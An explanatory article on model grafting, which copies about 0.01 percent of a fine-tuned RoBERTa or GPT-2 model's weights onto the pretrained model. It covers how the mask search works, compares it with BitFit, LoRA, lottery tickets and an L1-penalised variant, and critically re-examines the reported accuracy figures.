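# Model grafting: copying a tiny share of fine-tuned weights onto a pretrained model

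## Fine-tuning, and the question of where a new skill is stored

Model grafting is a technique for finding out which parts of a language model matter after fine-tuning, which is further training for a new task. It copies a very small share of the fine-tuned model's weights into the pretrained version of the same model. If the resulting hybrid does the task almost as well as the fine-tuned model, then those few weights, combined with the rest of the pretrained model, suffice for most of the new ability. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues introduced the technique at Princeton University in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) and tested it on RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 small, two small language models from 2019.

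### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its predictions depend on its weights (also called parameters), a long list of numbers that training adjusts to reduce the network's errors. Developers usually train a model in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses large quantities of ordinary text and needs no human labels because the correct answers are already in the text. RoBERTa and its relatives follow the approach of *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), in which a network learns to guess missing words from the context on both sides. Training selects 15 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage, replaces most of these with a blank, and adjusts the weights to make the original tokens more probable. To do this well over gigabytes of text, a network must learn a good deal about grammar and word meaning.

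In the second stage, fine-tuning, the developer starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews that people have marked as positive or negative. At each step the training algorithm uses a handful of examples to calculate which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, then moves the weight slightly that way. Fine-tuning needs far less data than pretraining. Devlin and colleagues added a single output layer to their pretrained network and, after fine-tuning, reached the best results of the time on eleven language tasks.

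Fine-tuning produces a second network of the same size and shape. Let θ_pre be the full list of pretrained weights and θ_ft the list after fine-tuning. Their difference, θ_ft − θ_pre, is called the movement. Almost all of its entries are nonzero because every training step updates every trainable weight, though most are very small. The network can now classify film reviews, but we cannot tell from a list of many millions of slight changes which ones gave it that ability.

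Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) objected in *BitFit* that full fine-tuning produces a separate large model for each task, which makes it hard to reason about what changed. They connected this problem to the more basic question of whether fine-tuning teaches a network new capabilities or merely exposes ones it acquired in pretraining. If it mostly exposes them, adjusting a small part of the network might be enough, and one could hope to find that part. Finding it would also be useful in practice. A developer who fine-tunes one model for hundreds of users would rather store a few thousand numbers per user than a whole network. A network that learns one task after another also tends to forget the earlier ones, which might be avoidable if one knew which weights to protect.

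Before 2023, researchers had mostly searched for skills among neurons, looking for units whose activity correlates with success at a task. Panigrahi and colleagues object that a neuron's activity depends on the input and on many upstream weights, so it does not tie the skill to any particular weights. They instead look for a small set of weights whose fine-tuned values, copied onto the pretrained model with every other weight left alone, nearly restore the performance of the full fine-tune. They call this search skill localization. In RoBERTa-base, copying about 0.01 percent of the weights, fewer than 8,500 of them, kept more than 95 percent of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task when the training set held 4,096 examples per class. The grafted models also gave more reliable confidence estimates and often did better on data unlike the training data.

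### The models and the tasks

RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) keeps BERT's design and fill-in-the-blank objective but was trained for longer, in bigger batches, and on more than 160 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 16. RoBERTa-base has twelve layers and roughly 125 million weights. BERT-base has 110 million, and the other 15 million or so come from RoBERTa's larger vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens.

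Panigrahi and colleagues train only about 85 million of these weights. They freeze the embeddings, the table that gives each token its 768 starting numbers, which holds about 38 million weights. They also freeze the output layer, which in the pretrained model is an exact copy of that table. Graft sizes such as 0.01 percent are shares of the 85 million trainable weights. Freezing the embeddings also improved accuracy under plain stochastic gradient descent, their default optimizer. GPT-2 small, the other model in the study, is about the same size as RoBERTa-base but predicts text from left to right instead of filling in blanks. It needed a graft five times as large, 0.05 percent.

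All thirteen tasks are text classification in English. Seven involve judging a single sentence or short text, and six involve judging the relation between two.

| Task | Input | What the model must decide |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentence from a film review | positive or negative |
| MR | film review | positive or negative |
| CR | customer review | positive or negative |
| MPQA | text from news articles | positive or negative |
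| TREC | question | type of answer wanted (person, place, number and so on) |
| AG News | news item | topic |
| Subj | sentence | subjective or objective |
| QNLI | question and a Wikipedia sentence | does the sentence contain the answer? |
| SNLI | two sentences | does the first imply the second, contradict it, or neither? |
| MNLI | two sentences from varied genres | the same three-way choice |
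| RTE | two passages | does the first imply the second or not? |
| MRPC | two sentences from the news | same meaning or not |
| QQP | two questions from the website Quora | same meaning or not |

Panigrahi and colleagues say that most of these tasks come from GLUE, but only six of the thirteen do: SST-2, QNLI, MNLI, RTE, MRPC and QQP. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced nine language-understanding tasks as a common benchmark. The discrepancy matters little for the results, but a "GLUE average" from another paper is not directly comparable, since only six of the nine tasks are used here. MRPC and QQP each have two classes of unequal size, so their scores are F1, which combines the share of true paraphrases a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct, rather than accuracy.

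Training sets are described as k-shot, where k is the number of labelled examples per class. Most results use 64-shot or 4096-shot sets, which for a two-class task hold 128 and 8,192 examples. For each setting, Panigrahi and colleagues draw five random training sets and report the average and spread. The 4096-shot setting is their default, and in it the fine-tuned model classifies every training example correctly. RTE has only about 2,500 training examples in total and MRPC about 3,700, so the "4096-shot" results on these tasks must use fewer distinct examples than the name implies. TREC has no 4096-shot result.

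### Prompts in place of a new output layer

A pretrained RoBERTa fills in blanks rather than producing labels such as "positive". The standard way to turn it into a classifier is to add a linear head, a small layer whose weights start out random. The head reads the vector the network computes for the CLS token, a special marker at the start of every input. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, point out that even a two-class task adds 2,048 weights to the larger RoBERTa model, which is a lot to learn from, say, 32 examples.

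Gao and colleagues use prompt-based fine-tuning as an alternative to a linear head. For the review "No reason to watch it.", the prompt appends "It was" and a blank, and the network's existing output layer computes the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" in that blank. The review is classified as positive if "great" is more probable and negative if "terrible" is. In two-sentence tasks, the blank goes between the sentences, and the candidate words are "Yes" and "No", plus "Maybe" if there are three classes. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the correct word more probable. With 16 examples per class, RoBERTa-large reached 92.7 percent accuracy on SST-2 with the prompt and 81.4 percent with a linear head. The gap was much larger on SNLI, where the accuracies were 77.2 and 48.4 percent.

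Panigrahi and colleagues use these hand-written prompts for nearly all their RoBERTa experiments, and separately confirm that sparse grafts also exist in models with a linear head. Beyond accuracy, prompts suit grafting because they add no new weights. Every weight in the fine-tuned model therefore has a pretrained value to revert to, whereas a new linear head starts from random values. Prompts also let the pretrained model attempt the task before any fine-tuning.

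### Other methods that make do with few weights

Several older methods also concentrate a task in a small part of a network, and they serve as the natural comparisons for a graft.

The lottery ticket hypothesis concerns pruning, the removal of weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, conjectured that a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained by itself, matches the accuracy of the whole in no more training steps. To find such a "winning ticket", they trained the full network, set the smallest-magnitude weights to zero, reset the remaining weights to their values before training, and trained again. In small image classifiers, the tickets were 10–20 percent of the size of the original network or smaller. Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, applied the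 method to BERT-base, using the pretrained weights as the starting values. They could remove between 40 and 90 percent of the weights, depending on the task. On MNLI, a ticket with 30 percent of the weights scored 82.6, against 82.4 for the full model and 67.5 for a random subnetwork of the same size. Even the smallest of these tickets keeps a tenth of the network, a thousand times the share in a 0.01 percent graft. In the pruning literature, 90 percent sparsity means that 90 percent of the weights are gone, whereas Panigrahi and colleagues write "0.01% sparsity" for a graft that contains 0.01 percent of them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, consider the hypothesis well supported but list efficiency and scalability as open problems and note the lack of an agreed experimental set-up.

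BitFit, the method of Ben-Zaken and colleagues, trains only a network's biases and the task's output layer and freezes everything else. Biases are the constants that most layers add to their outputs after multiplying the input by a matrix of weights. In BERT-base they make up 0.09 percent of all weights. Averaged over eight GLUE tasks, BitFit scored 82.4 with BERT-base, against 82.3 for full fine-tuning, and 84.6 with RoBERTa-base, against 85.3. It does best when training data are scarce and falls behind full fine-tuning as the data grow.

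In one control experiment, they trained a random 0.09 percent of the weights instead of the biases, and the average was 78.5. That is clearly worse than BitFit, but the average with the pretrained network entirely frozen was 62.1, so training a few random weights recovered about four fifths of the distance to full fine-tuning. Training can evidently adapt whichever weights it is allowed to change, so success with a small subset shows that the subset *can* hold the skill, but gives little evidence about where ordinary fine-tuning stores it.

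LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the pretrained weights and adds a correction to the large matrices in each layer. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has few numbers to train. For a 768 by 768 matrix, the thinnest possible pair (rank 1) has 1,536 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. According to *LoRA* (2021), the method cut the number of trainable weights for GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and matched or beat full fine-tuning on four families of models. It has since become one of the standard ways to adapt a large model, and Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, describe the growth of the literature on it as exponential. Although LoRA trains few numbers, the correction generally changes every entry of the matrix, so the method does not single out individual weights.

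Adapters are small modules that developers insert between the layers of a frozen pretrained network and train for each task. The original adapters, introduced by Houlsby and colleagues in 2019, amounted to 3.6 percent of the weights of BERT-large. Unlike LoRA, adapters slow the network down somewhat in use, because every input has to pass through them.

In form, grafting is closer to model stitching, an older technique that joins the first layers of one trained network to the remaining layers of another. Grafting also combines two models, but it can take any individual weight from either one instead of whole layers. Unlike lottery tickets, it returns the unselected weights to their pretrained values instead of setting them to zero, so the network keeps what it learned in pretraining. Unlike all the methods above, except some forms of stitching, it requires no training after the selection,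 because the selected weights take their values from ordinary fine-tuning. Panigrahi and colleagues emphasize this because they want to examine the fine-tuned model as it is, and retraining could produce a different mechanism for the same task. However, selecting the weights does require some optimization on labelled examples of the task.

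## How the grafted model is built and the mask is learned

The choice of weights for a graft takes the form of a mask, γ, a list with one entry for each weight. A 1 means that the graft takes the fine-tuned value, and a 0 means that it keeps the pretrained value. Panigrahi and colleagues write the grafted model as

θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre

where ⊙ stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry. Suppose fine-tuning moved a certain weight from 0.412 to 0.431. With a mask entry of 1 the formula gives 1 × 0.431 + 0 × 0.412, which is 0.431, and with an entry of 0 it gives 0.412. Collecting the terms differently yields an equivalent formula:

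θ_graft = θ_pre + γ ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_pre)

This version starts from the pretrained model and adds the movements of the selected weights. γ specifies which weights change, and a separate list gives their movements. A developer who already has the pretrained model needs to store only these positions and movements for each new task. At a graft size of 0.01 percent, that is at most 8,500 pairs of numbers, or about 68 kilobytes at four bytes per number, compared with about 340 megabytes for all 85 million trainable weights.

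The formula works with any mask. A mask of all ones gives the fine-tuned model, and a mask of all zeros gives the pretrained one. The hard part is finding a mask with very few ones whose grafted model still does the task.

### The ideal problem

Training measures a network's errors with a loss, a number that falls as the network gives more probability to the correct answers. Panigrahi and colleagues define the ideal mask as the one whose graft has the lowest loss on the task, among all masks with at most s ones.

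There are too many possible masks to try them all. With s at 8,500 and 85 million weights to choose from, the number of masks has more than 37,000 digits. Testing the weights one at a time would still take 85 million trials, and the results would be unreliable because a change in one layer may help only if the next layer changes too. Gradient descent, which trains the network itself, does not apply directly either, because it follows the slope of the loss, and the loss has no slope with respect to a mask entry that can only be 0 or 1.

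### A soft mask

The usual remedy is to let the mask take values between 0 and 1 during the search and to restore zeros and ones at the end. Panigrahi and colleagues introduce a list S with one real number for each weight and pass it through the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any real number into one between 0 and 1. They do not use σ(S) as the mask directly. They combine it with a fixed starting mask, γ_base:

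γ = γ_base ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ_base) ⊙ σ(S)

For a weight outside the base mask, the first term is zero, so the mask value is σ(S). For a weight inside it, the mask value is 1 − σ(S). In both cases, the weight keeps its base-mask status when σ(S) is near 0 and switches when σ(S) is near 1. Panigrahi and colleagues start S at values that make σ(S) close to 0, so the search begins almost exactly at the base mask and adds and removes weights from there.

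The base mask contains the weights that changed most in fine-tuning, in either direction. In the main experiments it holds the top 0.001 percent, about 850 weights, and the finished mask can hold at most 0.01 percent. When a graft reaches that limit, at least nine tenths of its weights come from the search. Grafting only the weights that changed most works much worse than grafting the learned region, but Panigrahi and colleagues find that many weights are in both the base mask and the finished one.

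Starting from a mask that already contains the largest weight changes is plausibly better than starting from an empty one. The search evaluates each further weight by its effect in the current network, and a network with those changes is a more realistic setting than the bare pretrained model. The starting mask also affects the final one. In a separate experiment, Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one RoBERTa-base model on eight tasks at once and learned a mask for each task, first from an empty base mask and then from one containing the 0.001 or 0.01 percent of weights that changed most. The larger the base mask, the more the eight final masks overlapped, because they had all started from the same weights.

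### How the search decides about one weight

Training S by gradient descent requires the slope of the loss with respect to each of its entries. Changing S_i changes the mask value γ_i, which changes weight i of the graft, which changes the loss, and the chain rule multiplies the three effects. For a weight outside the base mask,

slope for S_i = σ′(S_i) × (θ_ft,i − θ_pre,i) × g_i

Here σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid, σ(S) × (1 − σ(S)). The middle factor is the weight's movement. The last factor, g_i, is the loss gradient, or how fast the loss changes as weight i of the current graft increases. For a weight inside the base mask, the product has the opposite sign, because raising S_i removes the weight from the mask.

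The product of the last two factors estimates how much the loss would change if the fine-tuned value of a weight were copied. If a weight's movement is 0.02 and the loss falls by 5 for each unit of increase in the weight, the estimated change is 0.02 × (−5), or −0.1. This linear estimate is reasonable because movements are small. Gradient descent moves each entry of S against its slope, so outside the base mask, S_i rises when copying the weight would lower the loss, and the weight enters the graft. Inside the base mask, S_i rises when the movement raises the loss, and the weight drops out. Because the size of a movement matters only through the product, a tiny movement in a weight to which the loss is very sensitive can count for more than a large movement in a weight that hardly affects the loss.

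The gradient has to be taken at the current graft. The fine-tuned model makes no errors on its 4096-shot training set, so its loss gradients would be close to zero and carry little information. The graft starts near the pretrained model and still makes many errors, so its gradients are larger. They shrink as weights enter the mask and the errors diminish. If two weights have similar effects, adding one makes the other less useful, and small differences early in the search may determine which one ends up in the mask.

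All three factors in the slope are small. When σ(S) is 0.01, σ′(S) is about 0.0099. Most movements are also small, and the loss gradient for any single weight is usually small in a network of this size. If the three factors were, for illustration, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.01, their product would be 10^(−7). A step at a learning rate of 1 would then change S_i by one ten-millionth, but S_i must rise by several units for the weight to enter the graft. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore use a learning rate of 10^7, far above the 0.001 to 0.01 they use in ordinary training. With a rate of 10^7, the same step changes S_i by 1.

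They run 100 steps of stochastic gradient descent with 1,024 examples per step. In the 64-shot setting, the training set has fewer examples than that, so every step uses all of it. Large batches make sense with such a large learning rate because the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. If one noisy batch pushes an entry far up or down, later gradients will barely move it back.

For a two-class task with 4,096 examples per class, the 100 steps make 12.5 passes through the training data, or 102,400 examples. Fine-tuning on the same task takes 16,384 steps of two to eight examples each, or about 33,000 to 131,000 examples. Learning the mask therefore takes about as much computation as fine-tuning. It also trains as many numbers, since S has an entry for each of the 85 million weights, although each weight in the finished graft can take only one of two values.

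### A toy example

The following example uses an invented four-weight network to show the arithmetic. The base mask contains only weight 4, which changed most during fine-tuning. Every entry of S starts at −4.6, where σ(S) is 0.01. The learning rate is 5,000, which suits loss gradients far larger than those in a real network. The gradients stay fixed for simplicity, but in a real search they change at every step.

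| Weight | Movement | Loss gradient | Estimated change in loss if copied | Base mask | Mask value after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −5 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.01 | 8 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.001 | −40 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.1 | +0.003 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.26 |

For weight 1, the first slope is 0.0099 × 0.02 × (−5) = −0.00099. Multiplying it by the learning rate and reversing the sign gives an increase of 4.95 in S, which brings S to about 0.35 and σ(S) to 0.59. Weight 2 moved in the opposite direction, but its gradient also has the opposite sign, so it enters the graft too. Weight 3 moved only a thirtieth as much as weight 4, but it enters because the loss is very sensitive to it.

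Weight 4 has the largest movement, but it should be left out because copying it raises the loss slightly. The effect is so weak that the search takes nine steps to push the weight's mask value below one half. Rounding then gives the mask 1, 1, 1, 0. If only two weights could be copied, choosing by movement alone would select weights 4 and 1, and the loss would fall by an estimated 0.097. Choosing by the products would select weights 1 and 2, for an estimated fall of 0.18.

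The mask values in the table also cluster near 0 and 1, although training doesn't explicitly require this. The sigmoid is steepest in the middle, so a mask value changes faster as it approaches the middle and slows almost to a halt near either end.

### Keeping the graft small

The working formula drops the limit of s ones in the mask, so the search could add every weight whose movement lowers the loss even slightly, possibly millions of them. Panigrahi and colleagues rely on the starting point and the small number of steps to keep the graft small. They mention adding a penalty on the sum of σ(S) instead, but say that a few gradient steps seem to suffice.

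A rough calculation shows why stopping early has this effect. Suppose that copying a weight outside the base mask would lower the loss by a constant amount b. If the weight's mask entry σ(S) starts at a small value σ₀ and the learning rate is η, the entry reaches 0.5 after about 1/(σ₀ × η × b) steps. With σ₀ at 0.01 and η at 10^7, a weight needs a b of about 10^(−6) to enter the mask within 10 steps, but only about 10^(−7) to enter within 100. Each additional step therefore lowers the minimum benefit a weight needs to enter the mask.

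This makes one result on graft size hard to interpret. When Panigrahi and colleagues increased the training data for RoBERTa-base to as many as 50,000 examples per class, the smallest grafts they report held 0.03 percent of the weights, three times the usual size. They take this modest growth as a sign that each task needs a roughly fixed number of weights. But they also trained the masks for ten times as many epochs (passes through the data), and a longer search adds more weights to the graft regardless of how many the task needs.

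The starting value of S matters just as much. If σ₀ were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the minimum benefit would be ten times higher. Panigrahi and colleagues say only that σ(S) ≈ 0 at the start, and they don't state the threshold at which a soft value becomes a 1. Rounding at one half is the obvious rule, but keeping the s largest values would guarantee that the mask stays within its size limit. The two rules can select different weights, so anyone who wants to reproduce a particular mask would need to get the starting value and the cutoff rule from the paper's code.

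Rounding the soft mask values to zeros and ones changes the model. During the search, every unselected weight has a mask value slightly above 0, so it contributes a small fraction of its movement towards the fine-tuned model. One percent of the movement of 85 million weights could plausibly account for some of the soft graft's accuracy, and rounding removes that contribution. Panigrahi and colleagues report accuracies measured after rounding, for grafts of at most 8,500 weights.

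### A penalty in place of early stopping

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, adapted the search for a different purpose, model merging, which combines several fine-tuned models into one. They learn a mask for each task, add the selected movements for all the tasks to one pretrained model, and average the movements wherever masks overlap. Small masks overlap less, so fewer tasks compete for the same weight. Their version of the mask is simply γ = σ(S), and the search minimises

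task loss + λ × (sum of all entries of σ(S))

The second term is an L1 penalty, equal to λ times the sum of the mask values. Rounding σ(S) at the end gives a mask of zeros and ones.

He and colleagues claim two advantages over the original. One is that S defines the mask directly instead of defining where it departs from a base mask, which simplifies the computation. The two formulas differ only in notation. Since 1 − σ(S) equals σ(−S), the original is also a plain sigmoid, with the sign of S reversed for weights in the base mask, and gradient descent follows the same path either way. Any difference in the results must come from the starting values, the number of steps, the batch size or the penalty.

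The second advantage they claim is the penalty, which does change the search. It adds λ to the product in the slope, which becomes σ′(S_i) × (movement × loss gradient + λ). S_i now rises only if copying the weight would lower the loss by more than λ, which He and colleagues set to 0.00001. This minimum benefit stays fixed, whereas the one set by early stopping falls as the search goes on. The search can therefore run longer without the mask growing steadily.

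The learning rate is 10^7, as in the original. The search makes ten passes through 64 examples per class in batches of 16, or 80 steps for a two-class task. He and colleagues start S at 3 for the weights that moved most and at 0 for the rest. Because σ(0) is 0.5, the search begins with about half of every movement already in the model and then mostly removes weights, while the original search begins close to the pretrained model and mostly adds them. If the penalty is the plain sum in the formula, it alone would lower an entry of S that starts at 0 by 25 in the first step, which permanently shuts out that weight. The finished masks hold 1 percent of the weights, a hundred times the share in the original's main experiments.

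Learning twelve masks for RoBERTa-base and merging the results took 5,130 seconds, or about seven minutes per task. A 1 percent graft reportedly takes about 7 megabytes to store, compared with roughly 650 megabytes for the whole model.

The mask can also be learned without data from the task itself. He and colleagues tested GPT2-XL, a much larger relative of GPT-2 small, on three public benchmarks that have no separate training set. Learning masks on the same questions used for scoring would have inflated the scores, so they used three other datasets with similar purposes. With RoBERTa-base, learning masks from eight examples per class was enough for merged models to beat those built by selecting the weights that changed most during fine-tuning, and more examples improved them further.

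### Comparing the two searches

He and colleagues ran both procedures on two sets of fine-tuned models. The first is RoBERTa-base on twelve of the original study's thirteen tasks, leaving out AG News. The second is the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, on eight image classification tasks such as recognising traffic signs and satellite photographs. The table gives mean scores, where 1 is perfect. The merged scores come from a single model used for all the tasks in its set.

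| | 12 language tasks, RoBERTa-base | 8 vision tasks, CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune, one model per task | 0.811 | 0.905 |
| Graft, original search | 0.801 | 0.871 |
| Graft, L1 penalty | 0.804 | 0.895 |
| Merged model, original search | 0.763 | 0.781 |
| Merged model, L1 penalty | 0.759 | 0.799 |

The penalty produces a better graft on seven of the eight vision tasks, by 0.020 to 0.041, and ties on the other. On average, the graft scores 0.034 below the full fine-tune with the original search and 0.010 below with the new one. He and colleagues suggest that stopping early left the original masks incompletely optimized. This fits the results, since Panigrahi and colleagues chose their step count and learning rate for RoBERTa-base, and the same settings may stop the search too soon on a different network. The explanation remains a conjecture because the comparison doesn't include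 a longer run of the original search. It also doesn't report the graft size for the original masks, and a difference in size could account for part of the gap.

The L1 version has the higher mean score on the language tasks, but mainly because of one task, TREC, where it scores 0.918 against 0.884 for the original search. The means over the other eleven tasks differ by less than 0.001, and the original search gives the better graft on seven of the twelve tasks. Among the merged models, the original search is slightly ahead.

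Random variation could easily produce a gap of 0.003. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained on five different samples of 64 examples per class, the graft's score on a single task had a spread of between 0.2 and 5.0 percentage points. If those variations are independent, the mean over twelve tasks would vary by about 0.6 points between sets of samples, twice the gap. The difference between the two searches is probably less noisy, since both work on the same fine-tuned models, but He and colleagues report one score per task and no spread, so we cannot tell how much less. Their results support the claim that both searches bring RoBERTa-base to within about 0.01 of the full fine-tune, but give no good reason to prefer one search over the other on these language tasks. Even a clearer difference in scores would not show which mask comes closer to where fine-tuning stored the skill, because two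 quite different masks can score equally well.

### Grafting for newly learned facts

More recent work applies grafting to facts as well as to classification tasks. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, ask where a language model puts a fact it learns in fine-tuning, such as the name of a newly elected pope. The model might attach the new information to the person or thing as soon as the name appears in the text, retrieve it only just before making a prediction, or do both, with redundant routes to the same answer. A single fixed mask does not distinguish between these cases, because it applies the same selected weights to every word of the input.

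## How much accuracy a graft recovers

Panigrahi and colleagues report test scores for the graft and the fully fine-tuned model on every task. The first table shows the scores for RoBERTa-base with grafts of at most 0.01 percent of the weights. Scores are percentages (accuracy, or F1 for MRPC and QQP), and "kept" is the graft's score divided by the fine-tuned model's.

| Task | Fine-tuned, 64-shot | Graft | Kept | Fine-tuned, 4096-shot | Graft | Kept |
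|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 99.1 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 100.1 |
| CR | 90.2 | 89.5 | 99.2 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| MR | 85.0 | 85.2 | 100.2 | 89.7 | 89.1 | 99.3 |
| MPQA | 85.4 | 84.1 | 98.5 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 99.1 |
| TREC | 93.1 | 86.8 | 93.2 | – | – | – |
| AG News | 88.2 | 86.8 | 98.4 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 98.3 |
| Subj | 91.2 | 91.7 | 100.5 | 96.7 | 95.5 | 98.8 |
| *Single-sentence mean* | 89.1 | 87.7 | 98.4 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 99.2 |
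| QNLI | 77.8 | 76.7 | 98.6 | 88.0 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| SNLI | 76.5 | 72.1 | 94.2 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 95.7 |
| MNLI | 67.5 | 64.6 | 95.7 | 81.8 | 78.0 | 95.4 |
| RTE | 66.9 | 66.2 | 99.0 | 80.0 | 77.7 | 97.1 |
| MRPC | 82.5 | 76.9 | 93.2 | 90.0 | 86.2 | 95.8 |
| QQP | 68.7 | 66.9 | 97.4 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 95.9 |
| *Two-sentence mean* | 73.3 | 70.6 | 96.3 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 96.0 |

With 4,096 examples per class, the graft loses an average of 0.7 points on the single-sentence tasks and 3.4 points on the two-sentence tasks. On the four sentiment tasks (SST-2, CR, MR and MPQA), the loss is at most 0.8 points. Judging how two sentences relate seems to depend on more of the fine-tuning changes than judging the tone of one sentence does, or at least on changes that are harder for the search to find.

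### The 95 percent claim

The claim that the graft keeps at least 95 percent of the fine-tuned performance on every task is correct for RoBERTa-base in the 4096-shot setting, although five of the six two-sentence tasks exceed that threshold by less than 1.5 points. In the 64-shot setting, the graft falls below the threshold on TREC, SNLI and MRPC. The shortfall on TREC is 6.3 points, much larger than the spread between training samples (1.7 points for the fine-tuned model and 0.7 for the graft). When He and colleagues reran the original search on their own fine-tuned models, the graft again fell short on TREC, scoring 88.4 against the fine-tuned model's 93.8.

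GPT-2 small needs grafts of up to 0.05 percent, or 42,500 weights, and misses the line more often.

| Task | Fine-tuned, 64-shot | Graft | Kept | Fine-tuned, 4096-shot | Graft | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 99.8 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| CR | 87.4 | 87.5 | 100.1 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 101.4 |
| MR | 80.2 | 80.5 | 100.4 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 99.2 |
| MPQA | 85.2 | 85.5 | 100.4 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 99.7 |
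| AG News | 87.2 | 84.3 | 96.7 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 96.1 |
| Subj | 89.5 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 93.5 | 97.6 |
| QNLI | 53.9 | 54.1 | 100.4 | 81.9 | 79.8 | 97.4 |
| SNLI | 56.0 | 50.4 | 90.0 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 94.5 |
| MNLI | 45.1 | 42.2 | 93.6 | 72.3 | 67.6 | 93.5 |
| RTE | 51.8 | 51.9 | 100.2 | 66.7 | 65.7 | 98.5 |
| MRPC | 81.1 | 78.5 | 96.8 | 85.2 | 80.3 | 94.2 |
| QQP | 56.8 | 54.6 | 96.1 | 76.1 | 73.0 | 95.9 |

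Even with 4,096 examples per class, the grafts for SNLI, MNLI and MRPC keep less than 95 percent of the fine-tuned accuracy. Across both models and both settings, eight of the 49 pairs of scores are clearly below 95 percent, and one, GPT-2 on Subj with 64 examples per class, is almost exactly at 95 percent. Every graft keeps at least 90 percent. It would be more accurate to say that grafts of this size usually keep more than 95 percent of the fine-tuned accuracy and almost always more than 93 percent.

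Some of the highest figures in the GPT-2 table mean very little, because fine-tuning gave the model almost no accuracy above chance for a graft to recover. With 64 examples per class, the fine-tuned model scores 53.9 on QNLI and 51.8 on RTE, where guessing between two answers would score about 50. The grafts keep more than 100 percent of these scores.

When scores are high, a ratio of accuracies can also make a loss look smaller than it is. On Subj, the RoBERTa graft keeps 98.8 percent of the 4096-shot accuracy, but its error rate rises from 3.3 to 4.5 percent, so it makes about a third more mistakes than the fine-tuned model. On QNLI, the error rate rises by a little over a quarter, from 12.0 to 15.3 percent.

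### More training data and larger grafts

In their experiment with up to 50,000 examples per class, Panigrahi and colleagues merged the four sentiment tasks into one dataset, because no single task has more than about 10,000 training examples. The merged dataset still has far fewer than 50,000 per class.

Grafts of 0.03 percent, about 25,500 weights, scored 89.5 on the merged sentiment task, compared with 89.2 for the fine-tuned model. They scored 91.9 on AG News, compared with 92.8 for the fine-tuned model, 88.9 on QNLI, compared with 91.8, and 85.9 on SNLI, compared with 88.6. On all four tasks, the grafts kept more than 96 percent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. The graft grew threefold while the training data grew about twelvefold, but the mask search also ran longer, which makes that comparison hard to interpret.

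Making the graft four times larger again, at 0.12 percent of the weights, added 0.7 points on QNLI, 0.4 on SNLI and nothing on AG News. The 4096-shot models show the same pattern over a much wider range of graft sizes. Averaged over SST-2, AG News, QNLI and QQP, a 0.01 percent graft scores 86.1, a 0.1 percent graft 86.9, a 1 percent graft 87.2 and the full fine-tuned model 88.2. Going from 0.01 to 1 percent closes only about half of the gap to the full model. Very few weights therefore recover most of the accuracy that fine-tuning adds, but not the last point or so. That last point may be spread over millions of small changes, or the search, which runs for a fixed 100 steps, may miss the weights responsible.

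### The share of the gain

The kept percentage has a more basic flaw. It credits the graft with whatever the pretrained model could already do, including whatever it would get right by chance. A better measure is the share of the gain, which divides the graft's improvement over the pretrained model by the fully fine-tuned model's improvement over it:

share of the gain = (graft − pretrained) / (fine-tuned − pretrained)

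On this measure, a graft that copies nothing scores 0 and a graft that matches the fine-tuned model scores 1, whatever the task. Panigrahi and colleagues use the same formula when they fine-tune one model on eight tasks at once, but they report no pretrained scores for the single-task models above. The score of a graft of randomly chosen weights is a workable substitute, because copying 8,500 random weights hardly changes the network. The score barely moves even when the random graft is ten times larger (on QNLI it stays at 50.7). The next table uses these random-graft scores for RoBERTa-base in the 4096-shot setting, the only one for which they are available.

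| Task | Stand-in for pretrained | Graft, 0.01% | Fine-tuned | Kept by copying nothing | Kept by the graft | Share of the gain | Share of the gain, 1% graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.8 | 92.4 | 92.3 | 84% | 100% | 101% | 100% |
| AG News | 65.8 | 91.1 | 92.7 | 71% | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| QNLI | 50.7 | 84.7 | 88.0 | 58% | 96% | 91% | 96% |
| QQP | 51.6 | 76.3 | 79.6 | 65% | 96% | 88% | 97% |

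For QNLI, the graft recovers (84.7 − 50.7) / (88.0 − 50.7), or about 91 percent, of the accuracy that fine-tuning added. The ratio of accuracies is higher, at 96 percent. For QQP, the recovered share is 88 percent. Both shares are high for one weight in ten thousand, but unlike the ratios of accuracies, they are below 95 percent.

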